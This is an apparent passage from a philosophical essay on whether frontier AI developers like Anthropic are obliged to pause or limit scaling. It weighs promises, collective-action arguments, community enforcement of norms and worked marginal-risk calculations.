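There is some support for reading Anthropic's own plans as its autonomous obligations and its industry-wide recommendations as heteronomous ones. Anthropic says it expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do. It also thinks the best way to implement the recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, which is close to saying that the community has good reason to enforce them.

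But a company chooses its plans partly because they are achievable, while an autonomous obligation depends on a sufficient moral reason. Anthropic might plan to do less than it should, or more. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more with little added burden, for example a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. If these measures would reduce a serious risk without burdening the company much, it may be obliged to take them even though they aren't on its list.

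A heteronomous obligation is also stronger than a "recommendation." If the community has sufficient reason to enforce the industry standards, those standards apply to Anthropic now. Anthropic can't postpone the obligation until Congress acts or OpenAI agrees, although it may be fair for it to ask for time to comply.

The commitments about competitors fit partly with an individual duty and partly with a shared one. When Anthropic is clearly in the lead, nobody else is about to create the same danger, so the replacement argument fails and even the difference principle supports restraint. Restraint in that case looks like an autonomous obligation. When all the relevant competitors have strong protections, matching those protections looks more like Johnson's duty to keep an agreement once there is one. The appendix has no duty of restraint for the situation between these two, where the mixed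 view would require one if Anthropic's own model added a serious risk.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this difficulty. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, and it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it has to explain the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust have to approve. So a developer can write the replacement argument into its own rules and set requirements for using it. These requirements are mostly disclosure, though, and a company can be candid about its reasons for doing something and still be wrong to do it.

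### Did Anthropic break a promise?

A promise can create an obligation that wasn't there before. If I promise to drive you to the airport, the fact that you could take a taxi doesn't excuse me from driving you. Similarly, a developer with no prior duty to pause might acquire an autonomous one by promising to pause. So it matters whether Anthropic's 2023 policy was a promise or only a description of what the company intended at the time.

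GovAI reports that many people took the pause commitment to be binding, and that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has made a similar complaint, and his charges, as listed by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei answered by listing costly things the company had done, such as supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, and delaying its Mythos model. These examples show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't address the complaint about promises, because Anthropic made each choice when it came up and could have chosen otherwise.

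Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always said it would revise its old policy. They can also cite the policy's exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections when a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. The exception gives them less support, because Anthropic said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and so did not claim that the exception applied. Anthropic replaced the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and invoking the exception.

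GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the change, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have attracted far more attention than reporting that the risk is high and deploying anyway. GovAI became more positive after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have honored the commitment and fallen behind, or used the exception to it, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment that the company won't follow in practice.

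This seems right as advice about what Anthropic should have published in February 2026, but it is weaker as a defence of the company's conduct as a whole. If Anthropic never expected to pause alone, it should have said so clearly in 2023, when people were deciding whether to trust it. Being honest about an intention also doesn't justify it. A friend who promised to drive me to the airport treats me better if he warns me that he won't than if he doesn't show up, but he may still owe me the lift.

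### Telling a conditional commitment from an excuse

A developer's offer to hold back if others do can be serious, since countries sign arms agreements on such terms, but it can also be a way of never having to do anything. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, describes an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did as one "that never has to be kept". The condition alone does not justify that description. To be serious, though, such an offer needs a recognisable trigger, a way for others to check it, and some effort by the company to make the trigger happen.

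The trigger also has to be able to start the process. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises forever while scaling as fast as they like. It would be better for each to promise to stop on 1 March if, by 1 February, the other has made the same promise and admitted inspectors. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the first kind of promise, since it applies only once they are already careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. That is a reasonable question for anyone who cites the lack of coordination as a reason not to pause, though Amodei also has other objections to a pause.

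Events in November 2026 tested whether outsiders could recognise Anthropic's trigger. METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

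These statements are consistent, because one is about a released model and the other about where research is going. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, which is a condition of its commitment for when it is in the lead. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a timeframe for the acceleration Anthropic expects. Even a reader who knew exactly how far Anthropic led its rivals couldn't tell whether it now had to delay.

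METR's review was a real check, and Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures, such as finishing a set of tests three days late in 2024. But much of the policy still relies on the company's own judgement. GovAI's complaint that Anthropic is grading its own homework also applies to the goals. One goal was for the company to find ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its rewards programme. Anthropic planned to judge this by its own report, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as complete. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the delay announced in November, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training begins.

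According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that Anthropic had undertaken that delay "proactively" and would extend it if safety and security progress by January was unsatisfactory. That goes further than promising to act only if others do, and it is some evidence that the company accepts a duty to show restraint in the meantime. But for rivals to rely on such a pause in an agreement, someone outside the company would have to confirm the dates and the standard for resuming.

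A company that blames a collective action problem also has to help solve it. GovAI argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to obtain stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning required. That standard applies Johnson's duty to a developer, and it is still a fair way to judge the company's lobbying. According to Calvin, a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked that autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly calling for federal limits on the pace of AI and arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic will show whether its condition is a sincere offer by which kind of bill it spends its money and influence on.

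## The case that the community may demand restraint whatever each developer's own reasons

A company that uses the replacement argument compares two futures that differ only in what the company does. A community deciding whether to back a norm has to compare a future in which people generally follow the norm with one in which they don't.

### Judging many acts together

Skjerve and Lavik offer this argument to readers whom the pharmacist example did not persuade. They grant the difference principle for the sake of argument, so a driver whose Sunday trip makes no expected difference has no autonomous obligation to stay at home. But when the neighbours consider whether to disapprove of driving for fun, they are deciding whether to discourage a whole set of trips, and nobody disputes that the set does severe harm. How little a single trip adds is irrelevant to that decision.

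Speed limits work the same way. A skilled driver on an empty road at night endangers almost nobody by driving slightly over the limit. The town still has good reason to fine him, because a rule that exempted skilled drivers on empty roads would soon exempt everyone who thought himself skilled. So a community can be right to enforce a norm even against some harmless acts, if a norm with finer exceptions would work much worse.

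According to Skjerve and Lavik, the heteronomous obligation to drive less depends on two conditions. People must have reason to believe that private citizens as a group would serve the common good or justice by emitting much less greenhouse gas, and that social control may change what people do. Skjerve and Lavik assume that the first condition holds, because everyone would be better off if nobody drove for fun and because it is unjust for a fairly small group to damage the environment for everybody else.

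To support the second condition, Skjerve and Lavik note that people will probably wish their neighbours a nice trip if they say they are flying to Barcelona for the weekend, but condemn and exclude them if they make openly racist remarks. They think attitudes to luxury emissions could change too, and quickly. They point to the Me Too movement, in which a handful of people publicly condemned certain behaviour by men towards women, and standards changed within a very short time without much help from politicians.

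Even when both conditions hold, the community may lack sufficient reason to back a norm. A norm can do some good and change people's behaviour and still not be worth enforcing, for example if neighbours would have to spy on one another. The definition requires a *sufficient* reason, so the burdens of enforcement count too.

### Voting

Skjerve and Lavik hold that because a single vote almost never decides an election, the duty to vote can only be heteronomous (imposed from outside), even though many people have internalized it. This is awkward for Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, who accept that individuals may be required to take steps to get governments to do their job. If voting is one of those steps, their own arguments count against requiring it.

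Voting is a weaker example than it looks, because one vote may have considerable expected value. If, for illustration, a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a close national election, and the better result is worth $50 to each of 300 million people, the vote's expected value to the country is $1,500. Skjerve and Lavik mention such calculations in a note but don't think anyone has argued convincingly that a single vote has more than a minimal effect.

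A clearer case is a voter in a district that one party always wins easily. Her vote has practically no chance of mattering, but the community may still have good reason to want her to turn out, because a norm of voting would not last long if people ignored it wherever the polls looked one-sided. A developer is in the same position if its rivals would replace all the work it gave up.

### Diplomats who could park anywhere

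Skjerve and Lavik claim that a country can hardly root out corruption by law while its citizens see nothing wrong with it. In support, they cite Fisman and Miguel's *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), a study of parking by United Nations diplomats in New York.

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity allowed these diplomats to ignore parking fines. In about five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption left more tickets unpaid, even after allowing for differences in national income and government pay. Some diplomats therefore followed the rules without the threat of fines, which supports the view that norms matter.

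Then the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%. Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 a year and Egypt's to 0.33. The moral norms of Kuwait and Egypt can hardly have changed that fast. Fisman and Miguel judge that enforcement had a larger effect in this setting than differences in countries' norms. This counts against the claim that law is almost powerless over people who see nothing wrong in what they do.

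A law may still need moral support, but mainly among those who enforce it. New York's officials did not want to let foreign diplomats off, whereas in a corrupt country the police and judges often share the attitudes of the people they are supposed to control. If the enforcers' support is what mainly matters, a limit on scaling could work even if every developer resented it, as long as regulators and the voters behind them took it seriously.

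The study also gives some reason not to rely on a company's good character. Diplomats broke the parking rules more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was particularly large among those from low-corruption countries. Parking is very different from developing frontier models, but a careful company that sees its rivals get away with carelessness for years may also become less careful.

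### The argument restated for AI developers

For AI developers, the argument has four premises:

1. In deciding whether to back a norm, a community should consider what would happen if developers generally followed it, and not what one developer's compliance would achieve.
2. It would serve the common good or justice if frontier developers as a group scaled more slowly, or withheld their most dangerous models.
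3. Social control, including law, can get them to do so.
4. The benefits of this control would outweigh its costs.

Each developer therefore has a heteronomous obligation to hold back, even if its own restraint would change nothing. The fourth premise adds to Skjerve and Lavik's two conditions, for the reason already given.

The first premise seems sound. The second is harder to defend for AI than for joyguzzling, because a slowdown might delay valuable medicines. But its appeal to justice doesn't depend entirely on whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because imposing a risk on people without their consent may be unjust even if the outcome is likely to be good.

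The third premise raises a problem about who belongs to the community. The definition refers to the community that a person belongs to, and American and Chinese developers may not belong to the same one in the relevant sense. If Americans enforce a limit that leaves out developers elsewhere, the replacement argument applies again, this time to countries rather than individual developers. The community deciding on the norm then has to ask what it can achieve by restraining only some developers.

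Another difficulty is that companies may not respond to disapproval as people do. In *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, Stephanie Collins follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in defining a social norm as a rule people follow on condition that they believe most others in their circle follow it and most think everyone in the circle should. Collins thinks individuals should promote such norms to fight climate change, but warns that her argument may not apply straightforwardly to companies.

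Her own proposal may offer a way round this. She favours a norm under which *individuals* expect one another to challenge organisations that extract, burn or finance fossil fuels. The counterpart for AI would be a norm among engineers, investors and customers. An engineer might turn down a job at a reckless company because she expects her colleagues to do the same and to think less of her if she doesn't.

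### Obligation and warranted blame

Like Skjerve and Lavik, other philosophers have connected obligation with what people may do to someone who fails to meet it. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it by the law, public opinion or conscience. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard proposed that an act is wrong if, absent an excuse, it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry.

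In *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, Stephen Darwall calls it a conceptual truth that obligatory acts are the kind it would be blameworthy to omit without an excuse. He thinks that when we blame someone, we make a demand as members of the moral community. In *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017), he adds that obligation is connected with accountability in a way that moral reasons, however weighty, are not. For instance, someone may have very strong moral reasons to give a kidney to a stranger even though no one is entitled to demand it.

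These theories support the idea that obligation is partly about what others may demand, but they differ over what justifies the demand. Mill comes closest to Skjerve and Lavik, who think the good effects of social control help to justify it. Gibbard and Darwall ask whether anger or blame *fits* what the person did. If a billionaire offered to fund a hospital if you got angry at a harmless stranger, you would have an excellent reason to try, but your anger would not fit, because the stranger would have done nothing wrong.

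This difference bears on the charge that Sinnott-Armstrong shifts between the two meanings of obligation. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong write that someone who violates a moral requirement without justification or excuse does wrong and becomes "liable to some negative sanction". Skjerve and Lavik reply that doing wrong is about the agent's own justification, while liability is about whether sanctions are appropriate, and that one can hold without the other.

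The charge is only partly fair. If Darwall is right, liability to blame is part of what obligation means, so mentioning both together isn't a confusion. Sinnott-Armstrong also seems to recognize two questions, though he uses the word "obligation" for only one of them. He allows that the public might be justified in condemning wasteful driving even though no individual driver violates an obligation. Skjerve and Lavik can fairly say that his case for the driver gives us no reason to reject a norm against driving for fun.

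### Blaming someone who had no reason to act differently

Darwall's theory also creates a serious problem for Skjerve and Lavik. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he argued that it makes no sense to blame someone for an act while granting that she had sufficient reason to do it. Douglas Portmore relies on a similar premise in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). Someone who does what she has sufficient reason to do has responded correctly to her reasons, so it is hard to see what we would be blaming her for.

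If a developer's reasons to hold back did not outweigh its reasons to go ahead, it had sufficient reason to go ahead. On this view, nobody can fittingly blame it for doing so. If the community's demand could still give it a heteronomous obligation to hold back when its own reasons gave it no autonomous one, the community would be permitted to blame a developer that did not deserve blame.

Skjerve and Lavik need a case in which the community may blame an agent that did nothing wrong by its own reasons. Saying that the developer did wrong but has an excuse describes the opposite case. As Kelly (2018) explains in *What Is an Excuse?*, judging that an act is wrong differs from judging that the agent is to blame, and someone with an excuse has acted wrongly without being to blame.

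One reply is that a community can control companies without blaming them. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Similarly, a regulator can refuse a licence to a company that has done nothing wrong. This reply defends the argument for legal limits, but not for the condemnation, guilt and shame that Skjerve and Lavik mainly have in mind.

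Another reply is that blame can give someone a reason she didn't have before. Bernard Williams suggested in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989) that blame is sometimes *proleptic*, meaning that it treats a person as already having a reason that she may acquire by being blamed. An executive who cares little about the risk but wants her critics' respect might come to have a reason to hold back if they blame her. This explains how blame can do some good. But she may not have deserved the blame when it began, and a wish for respect isn't obviously a moral reason.

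A better reply is that we can blame the company if it lobbies against a rule that would stop every developer. It may have sufficient reason to support such a rule even if it has no sufficient reason to stop alone. But Darwall's objection seems to succeed for a company that has done all it can to bring about a rule and can't lower the risk by stopping. We may be justified in making that company stop, but not in treating it as a wrongdoer for not having stopped already.

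### Useful pressure and real obligation

One might also object that Skjerve and Lavik explain when social pressure is useful and then call the result an obligation. A community might have good reason to condemn an innocent company if doing so would frighten the others into being careful, even though the innocent company hadn't violated any obligation.

Their definition can handle this example because it concerns reasons for backing a *norm*. A community that backs a norm against dangerous training runs penalises the companies that carry them out, and punishing a company that didn't would not enforce that norm. Considerations of justice would also count against a norm that burdened only the smallest developer because it was the easiest to bully.

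Anyone who looks to the concept for guidance still faces a problem. If a chief executive asks why she should hold back, and the answer is that other people would be right to make her, that gives them a reason to act but does not yet give her one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman may leave you no choice but to hand over your money, but you have no obligation to do so.

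Unlike a gunman, a community with good reasons makes a justified demand, so the company has no right to complain that it is wronged when the community stops it. But people usually mean more by an obligation than having no right to complain. Knowing that the company has no such right is enough for voters deciding whether to support a limit, but not for an engineer at the company who wants to know whether she may help with the next training run.

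### Blaming a company for what its rivals also do

Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2005 that blaming someone "is normally counterproductive when the agent is acting no worse than other people". He may be right about how people react, since Collins cites research finding that people dislike "moral rebels". Collins also notes that if someone loudly gives up a flight, her friends may think she is showing off and turn on her instead of changing their minds.

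Skjerve and Lavik point out that this remark concerns what a community has reason to do, not the driver's own reasons. So it is an objection to their second condition, that social control can change behaviour. The objection can't hold in every case, since people once condemned slavery where it was common. If blaming common conduct always backfired, no norm against common conduct could begin. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong limit their claim to circumstances where no social norm forbids joyguzzling, but such a norm won't appear unless somebody is the first to object.

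This should be easier with AI than with driving, because critics can name a handful of companies and hold them all to one standard, so nobody has to feel singled out. Sinnott-Armstrong's warning is more relevant when critics focus on the developer that talks most about safety. That developer is the easiest to embarrass, because a rival that never promised anything can't be accused of breaking its word. If the more careful company always gets more of the blame, other companies will learn to promise less.

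Penalties can also backfire. Collins describes a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) of childcare centres in Israel where parents often collected their children late. When the centres introduced a fine, more parents came late, arguably because lateness had changed from something that risked disapproval into a service they could buy. A rich developer might likewise treat a fine for exceeding a limit as part of the price of a larger model. New York had issued parking fines to diplomats for years, but their conduct changed when the city began to take away their licence plates.

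### How a rule in force changes a developer's own reasons

Once a community enforces a norm, a developer may acquire the autonomous obligation that it lacked before, most directly because it is assured that others will comply. Suppose four developers each have a project that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Without a rule, if one stops, the other three expand until the total is back at four points, so stopping achieves nothing. If a rule holds back the other three, nobody takes over the fourth developer's work, and its compliance lowers the risk by a full point. Under the difference principle, it now has a reason to hold back that it didn't have without the rule.

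This is the best answer to a company that relies on the replacement argument, because it accepts everything the company has said. It works only to the extent that the rule restrains other companies. If a large rival is exempt or cheats extensively, it may do some of the work the company gives up, and the company regains part of its excuse.

Fairness to its rivals may also require a developer to comply with a limit. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. A company that keeps scaling while its rivals obey a limit gains on them because they obey it. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't obligate you by giving you benefits you never asked for. If your neighbours set up a public address system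 and take turns entertaining the street, you don't owe them a day of your own just because you have enjoyed listening. His objection is weaker against a company that uses its rivals' restraint to win their customers.

Legitimate authority provides another reason. In an example from *How to Think About Law as Morality*, a legislature adopts a new traffic code and tells other agencies to post and enforce lower speed limits, which may give people a moral obligation to drive more slowly. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A regulator that could see every developer's test results might know more than any one company about how close the industry was to a disaster. A developer would then have good reason to comply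 even if it thought the regulator's limit somewhat too strict.

The threat of a penalty gives a developer a self-interested reason for restraint, whereas an autonomous obligation requires a moral one. A company that cared only about money would risk a $5 billion fine for an early release that would earn it $2 billion if it put the chance of being caught below 40%. Penalties can still matter morally, though indirectly, because they make rivals more likely to comply.

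### Before the rule exists

All these reasons depend on a norm that people actually follow or enforce. If a norm ought to be in force but isn't, it gives a developer no assurance about its rivals, and those rivals aren't yet making sacrifices that the developer could exploit. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong denies that an act is wrong just because it ought to be illegal, so the driver in his example needn't pay a fuel tax that the government has failed to levy.

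Thomas Nagel defended a general version of this view in 1981. He thought it is sometimes proper to force people to do something even though it isn't true that they should do it without being forced. For example, he thought the state may tax people to support the poor, but that without such a tax it is unreasonable to insist that they contribute voluntarily. If he is right, it may also be proper to force a developer that calls for a limit on scaling to observe one, but unreasonable to insist that it limit its scaling voluntarily when no limit is imposed.

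Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, argues that Nagel is wrong. The presumption in favour of liberty is strong, so forcing a competent adult to do something takes very strong reasons, and Edmundson thinks that reasons that strong must also apply to the person herself. He imagines a boy old enough to have a duty to pick up his clothes when his mother tells him to. She has a duty to make him do it but neglects it. If the reasons are important enough to impose a duty on her, and on him once she speaks, Edmundson thinks they are important enough to oblige him even if she never tells him to.

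Edmundson's real target is the rich egalitarian who believes that the state should take more of her money but keeps it because the state doesn't take it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about this in his own life, and Edmundson thinks he was right to worry. An executive who says that the government should slow her company down closely resembles this egalitarian.

But the argument works only if a voluntary act can replace the compulsory one. A rich person can give away what she ought to have paid in tax, and her gift will help somebody whatever other rich people do. Edmundson admits that some cases may have no adequate substitute, though he doesn't pursue them. A developer that says its rivals would replace its work is claiming to be in such a case, because its restraint would lower the risk under a general rule but not if it acted alone. If so, the reason for compelling it is a reason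 for compelling all developers, not a reason for one to stop alone. So Nagel seems right if rivals would replace all of the work. If they would replace only part of it, a developer that acts alone still achieves some of the benefit of restraint, and to that extent it is in the same position as the rich egalitarian.

Even if a company may wait for a common rule before limiting itself, it must wait in good faith. Edmundson describes someone who is untroubled because the call to act that would create his duty will never come. A frontier developer that lobbies against a limit, or for one full of loopholes, helps cause the lack of enforcement that it uses as an excuse. A developer should work for a common rule, give regulators the information they need to write one, and not rush through a dangerous training run before a limit takes effect. If its next model would add a serious risk that rivals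 would not create anyway, it has a reason to hold that model back whether or not there is a rule.

A norm can also take effect gradually. If three of a developer's four main rivals already follow a draft standard and let outsiders check that they do, the developer has much of the assurance that a law would provide, and the lack of a law is no longer a complete excuse.

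## How much risk one developer adds

Much of the disagreement about whether a developer has its own obligation to stop is about how much the total risk would fall if it stopped.

People in AI policy often call this amount *marginal risk*, the extra danger from one more AI system when others are already building dangerous ones. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, attacks the idea in *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from his newsletter The Real AI. He imagines a laboratory that experiments on viruses with such poor security that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is equally careless, which Krueger thinks obviously doesn't excuse their own carelessness.

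The arithmetic supports him. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting at least one pandemic, and two have a 21.4% chance. Closing either of the two lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, almost as much as the 11.4 points if it were the only one. So even someone who accepts the difference principle has to condemn both laboratories.

A commenter replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI by calling the marginal risk small, and that developers think they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising an accepted standard in AI policy, not particular people's reasons.

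### Ten developers at 1% each

Krueger counts between three and ten frontier developers, depending on who qualifies. Naively dividing the total risk equally among them gives each a share of between a tenth and a third. He doubts that dividing a chance of human extinction by three or ten would make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

Suppose ten companies each run a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the ten chances are independent. The chance that all ten projects are safe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.44%, so the total risk is 9.56%. With nine projects it is 8.65%. If one company leaves, the risk falls by 0.91 percentage points, which means about 73 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

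In the earlier illustration about medicines, a six-month delay was worthwhile if the model's added risk was above 1 in 8,000. If ten developers contributed equally to the risk, each would fall below that figure only if the whole industry's risk were below about 1 in 800. If a company's leaders fear an industry-wide risk of several percent, the company's one-tenth share is still well above 1 in 8,000, so the delay would still be worthwhile.

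In Skjerve and Lavik's terms, this is closest to a drop-in-the-ocean case, as long as we count expected harm as harm. The contributions add up almost exactly. (The total is 9.6% and not 10% because more than one project may fail, and a second extinction adds nothing.)

### When the risks overlap

The commenter offered a different example, with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system built determines the outcome, because a safe one would stop the others from doing harm.

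The chance that at least one of the three builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The system is unsafe in 90% of those cases, so the total risk is 89.3%. With only two developers, the risk would be 86.4%. The third adds only 2.9 percentage points because its decision matters only in the 4% of cases where neither of the others succeeds, which makes this nearly an overkill case.

The commenter is right that one developer's contribution can be much less than a third of the total risk. But a small share of a large risk can still exceed a larger share of a smaller one. Here, 2.9 percentage points is about 230 million expected deaths, more than three times what each company adds in the ten-company example.

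Krueger also notes that a company with these numbers would have a selfish reason not to start, because acting alone it would have a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter wants to cooperate as long as the others will. In such a race, developers who believed the numbers would mainly need assurance that the others would hold back too.

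The number of developers and the total risk don't determine how much risk one developer adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario in which three companies race at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. If each company contributes equally and independently to that 75%, and the other two carry on as before, removing one lowers the risk by nearly 15 percentage points, to about 60%. That reduction is five times as large as the one in the commenter's example.

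At the other extreme, all the projects may fail or succeed together. Krueger accepts in a footnote that this is partly true of AI, because developers use similar technology and share the uncertainty about whether it is safe. If ten projects either all have the same hidden flaw or all lack it, and the chance that they have it is 1%, the total risk is 1% whether there are ten projects or nine. This case really is overkill, because one company would save nobody by leaving.

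A mixture of shared and separate risk is more plausible. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would make any of the ten projects fatal, and each project also has its own separate 1% risk. The total risk is 14.1%, and one company's exit lowers it by 0.87 percentage points, almost as much as it would if there were no shared flaw. So to excuse itself, a company has to show that hardly any of the risk is its own, not just that most of it is shared with rivals.

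Scaling may also be a threshold case. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster if so many companies scale at full speed that safety research can't keep up, and no chance otherwise. If the threshold is seven companies and ten are racing, one can leave without changing the risk. But if exactly seven are racing, any one of them can remove the whole risk by leaving. If nobody knows the threshold, and every number from one to ten is equally likely, a company that leaves a group of ten lowers the risk from 10% to 9%.

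| Invented example | Risk with every developer | Risk with one fewer | Reduction, in percentage points | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects with separate 1% risks | 9.6% | 8.6% | 0.9 | Drop in the ocean, counted in expected harm |
| Three developers racing to build the first decisive system | 89.3% | 86.4% | 2.9 | Nearly overkill |
| Ten projects with one shared 1% flaw | 1% | 1% | 0 | Overkill |
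| Ten projects with a 5% shared flaw and separate 1% risks | 14.1% | 13.2% | 0.9 | Mostly overkill, with separate drops |
| Ten companies and an unknown limit on safe pace | 10% | 9% | 1 | Threshold |

All these figures assume that the remaining developers don't react.

### Small steps from a moving baseline

The table compares the world with a developer's project to the world without it. Developers often assess marginal risk differently, by comparing a new model with something that already exists. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they choose different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models. When the baseline keeps changing, the total risk can rise undetected.

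Suppose a rule lets each company release a model that is up to 0.1 percentage points riskier than the riskiest model already available. If ten companies take turns and each releases four models a year, then after one year and 40 releases the riskiest model could be four percentage points riskier, even though every company obeyed the rule. Krueger criticizes this kind of rule because a company can shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and because ten companies taking the same steps raise the total ten times as fast as one. He says that a limit on the *rate* of increase would make more sense for a company acting alone, but that he hasn't seen anyone propose one.

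Comparison with existing technology can be a strict standard. European transport regulators use a principle called "overall at least as good" (GAMAB, from the French), which requires that a new system be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Under that principle, none of the 40 releases could have raised the risk above its starting level. But it wouldn't stop ten companies from matching the same dangerous model, and if each copy has its own chance of escaping control, the total risk still goes up.

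One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes close to excusing a company from stopping because another company's model is just as dangerous. The framework rates a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios, and the company promises to stop development if it can't reduce that risk. But if two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model uniquely enables a threat scenario, so this rule doesn't require either company to stop. The framework also has lower risk levels, based on how much a model helps an attacker. These have their own safeguards but don't include the promise to stop.

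There is a good case for judging a company by the marginal risk it adds when it is well behind the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models that anyone can download with the tools people already have. A model adds very little risk if it only does what cheap, available tools already do. This seems right for misuse, since a criminal gains little from a second tool that works no better than the first. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a new system may fail in its own way even if it is no more capable than an old one. According to the framework, most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so a developer that appeals to a baseline may not have measured its model against it.

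### When the others react

To include rivals' reactions, let *p* be the probability that a developer's own project causes a disaster. Let *S* be the probability that all the other developers avoid one if it stays in business, and *S′* the probability that they avoid one if it leaves. If the developer's risk is independent of theirs, the world is safe with probability (1 − *p*)*S* if it stays and *S′* if it leaves. Leaving lowers the total risk only if

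*S′* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Suppose *p* is 1% and *S* is 95%. The right-hand side is then 94.05%, so the total risk is 5.95% if the developer stays. The others' risk is currently 5%. If they don't react to the developer leaving, the total risk falls by 0.95 percentage points, which means 76 million fewer expected deaths. If their risk rises to 5.95%, leaving makes no difference, and if it rises to 7%, leaving adds 84 million expected deaths.

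A fairly small reaction from rivals can therefore change the sign. If five similar rivals make up that 5%, each would only have to become about a fifth more dangerous to cancel the benefit. But they might also become safer. Krueger notes that more developers intensify competition and may encourage risk-taking, in which case *S′* is higher than *S*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that adversaries may be less likely to race if you don't.

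The formula also applies to the replacement argument when rivals are less careful than the company that leaves. Suppose rivals take over a fraction *r* of its work, and the work is *k* times as dangerous when they do it. Their risk rises by about *r* × *k* × *p*, so leaving raises the overall risk if *r* × *k* is greater than *S*, which is 0.95 in this example. If rivals take over half the work and are twice as dangerous, *r* × *k* is 1 and leaving slightly raises the overall risk. If they are one and a half times as dangerous, it is 0.75 and leaving lowers the risk.

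So a careful company needs to claim only that the share of its work rivals would replace, multiplied by how dangerous those rivals would be, exceeds *S*. This can be true even if rivals would replace only part of its work. A company that is no safer than its rivals needs to claim that they would replace nearly all of it.

When risks overlap, *p* must mean the chance that the developer's project causes a disaster if no other project would. If ten projects share a single flaw, *p* is zero, because whenever one fails, the others do too. This definition avoids counting the same danger as both the developer's and its rivals'.

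### How quickly rivals catch up

The best public evidence on replacement is about how long one company takes to match another's model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. In July, its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had led this index for 352 days, far longer than any other model. After GPT-4 lost the lead, 17 models took it between then and June 2026. They kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for more than 98 days.

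The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for this, which could both be true. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance that rivals took a long time to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since.

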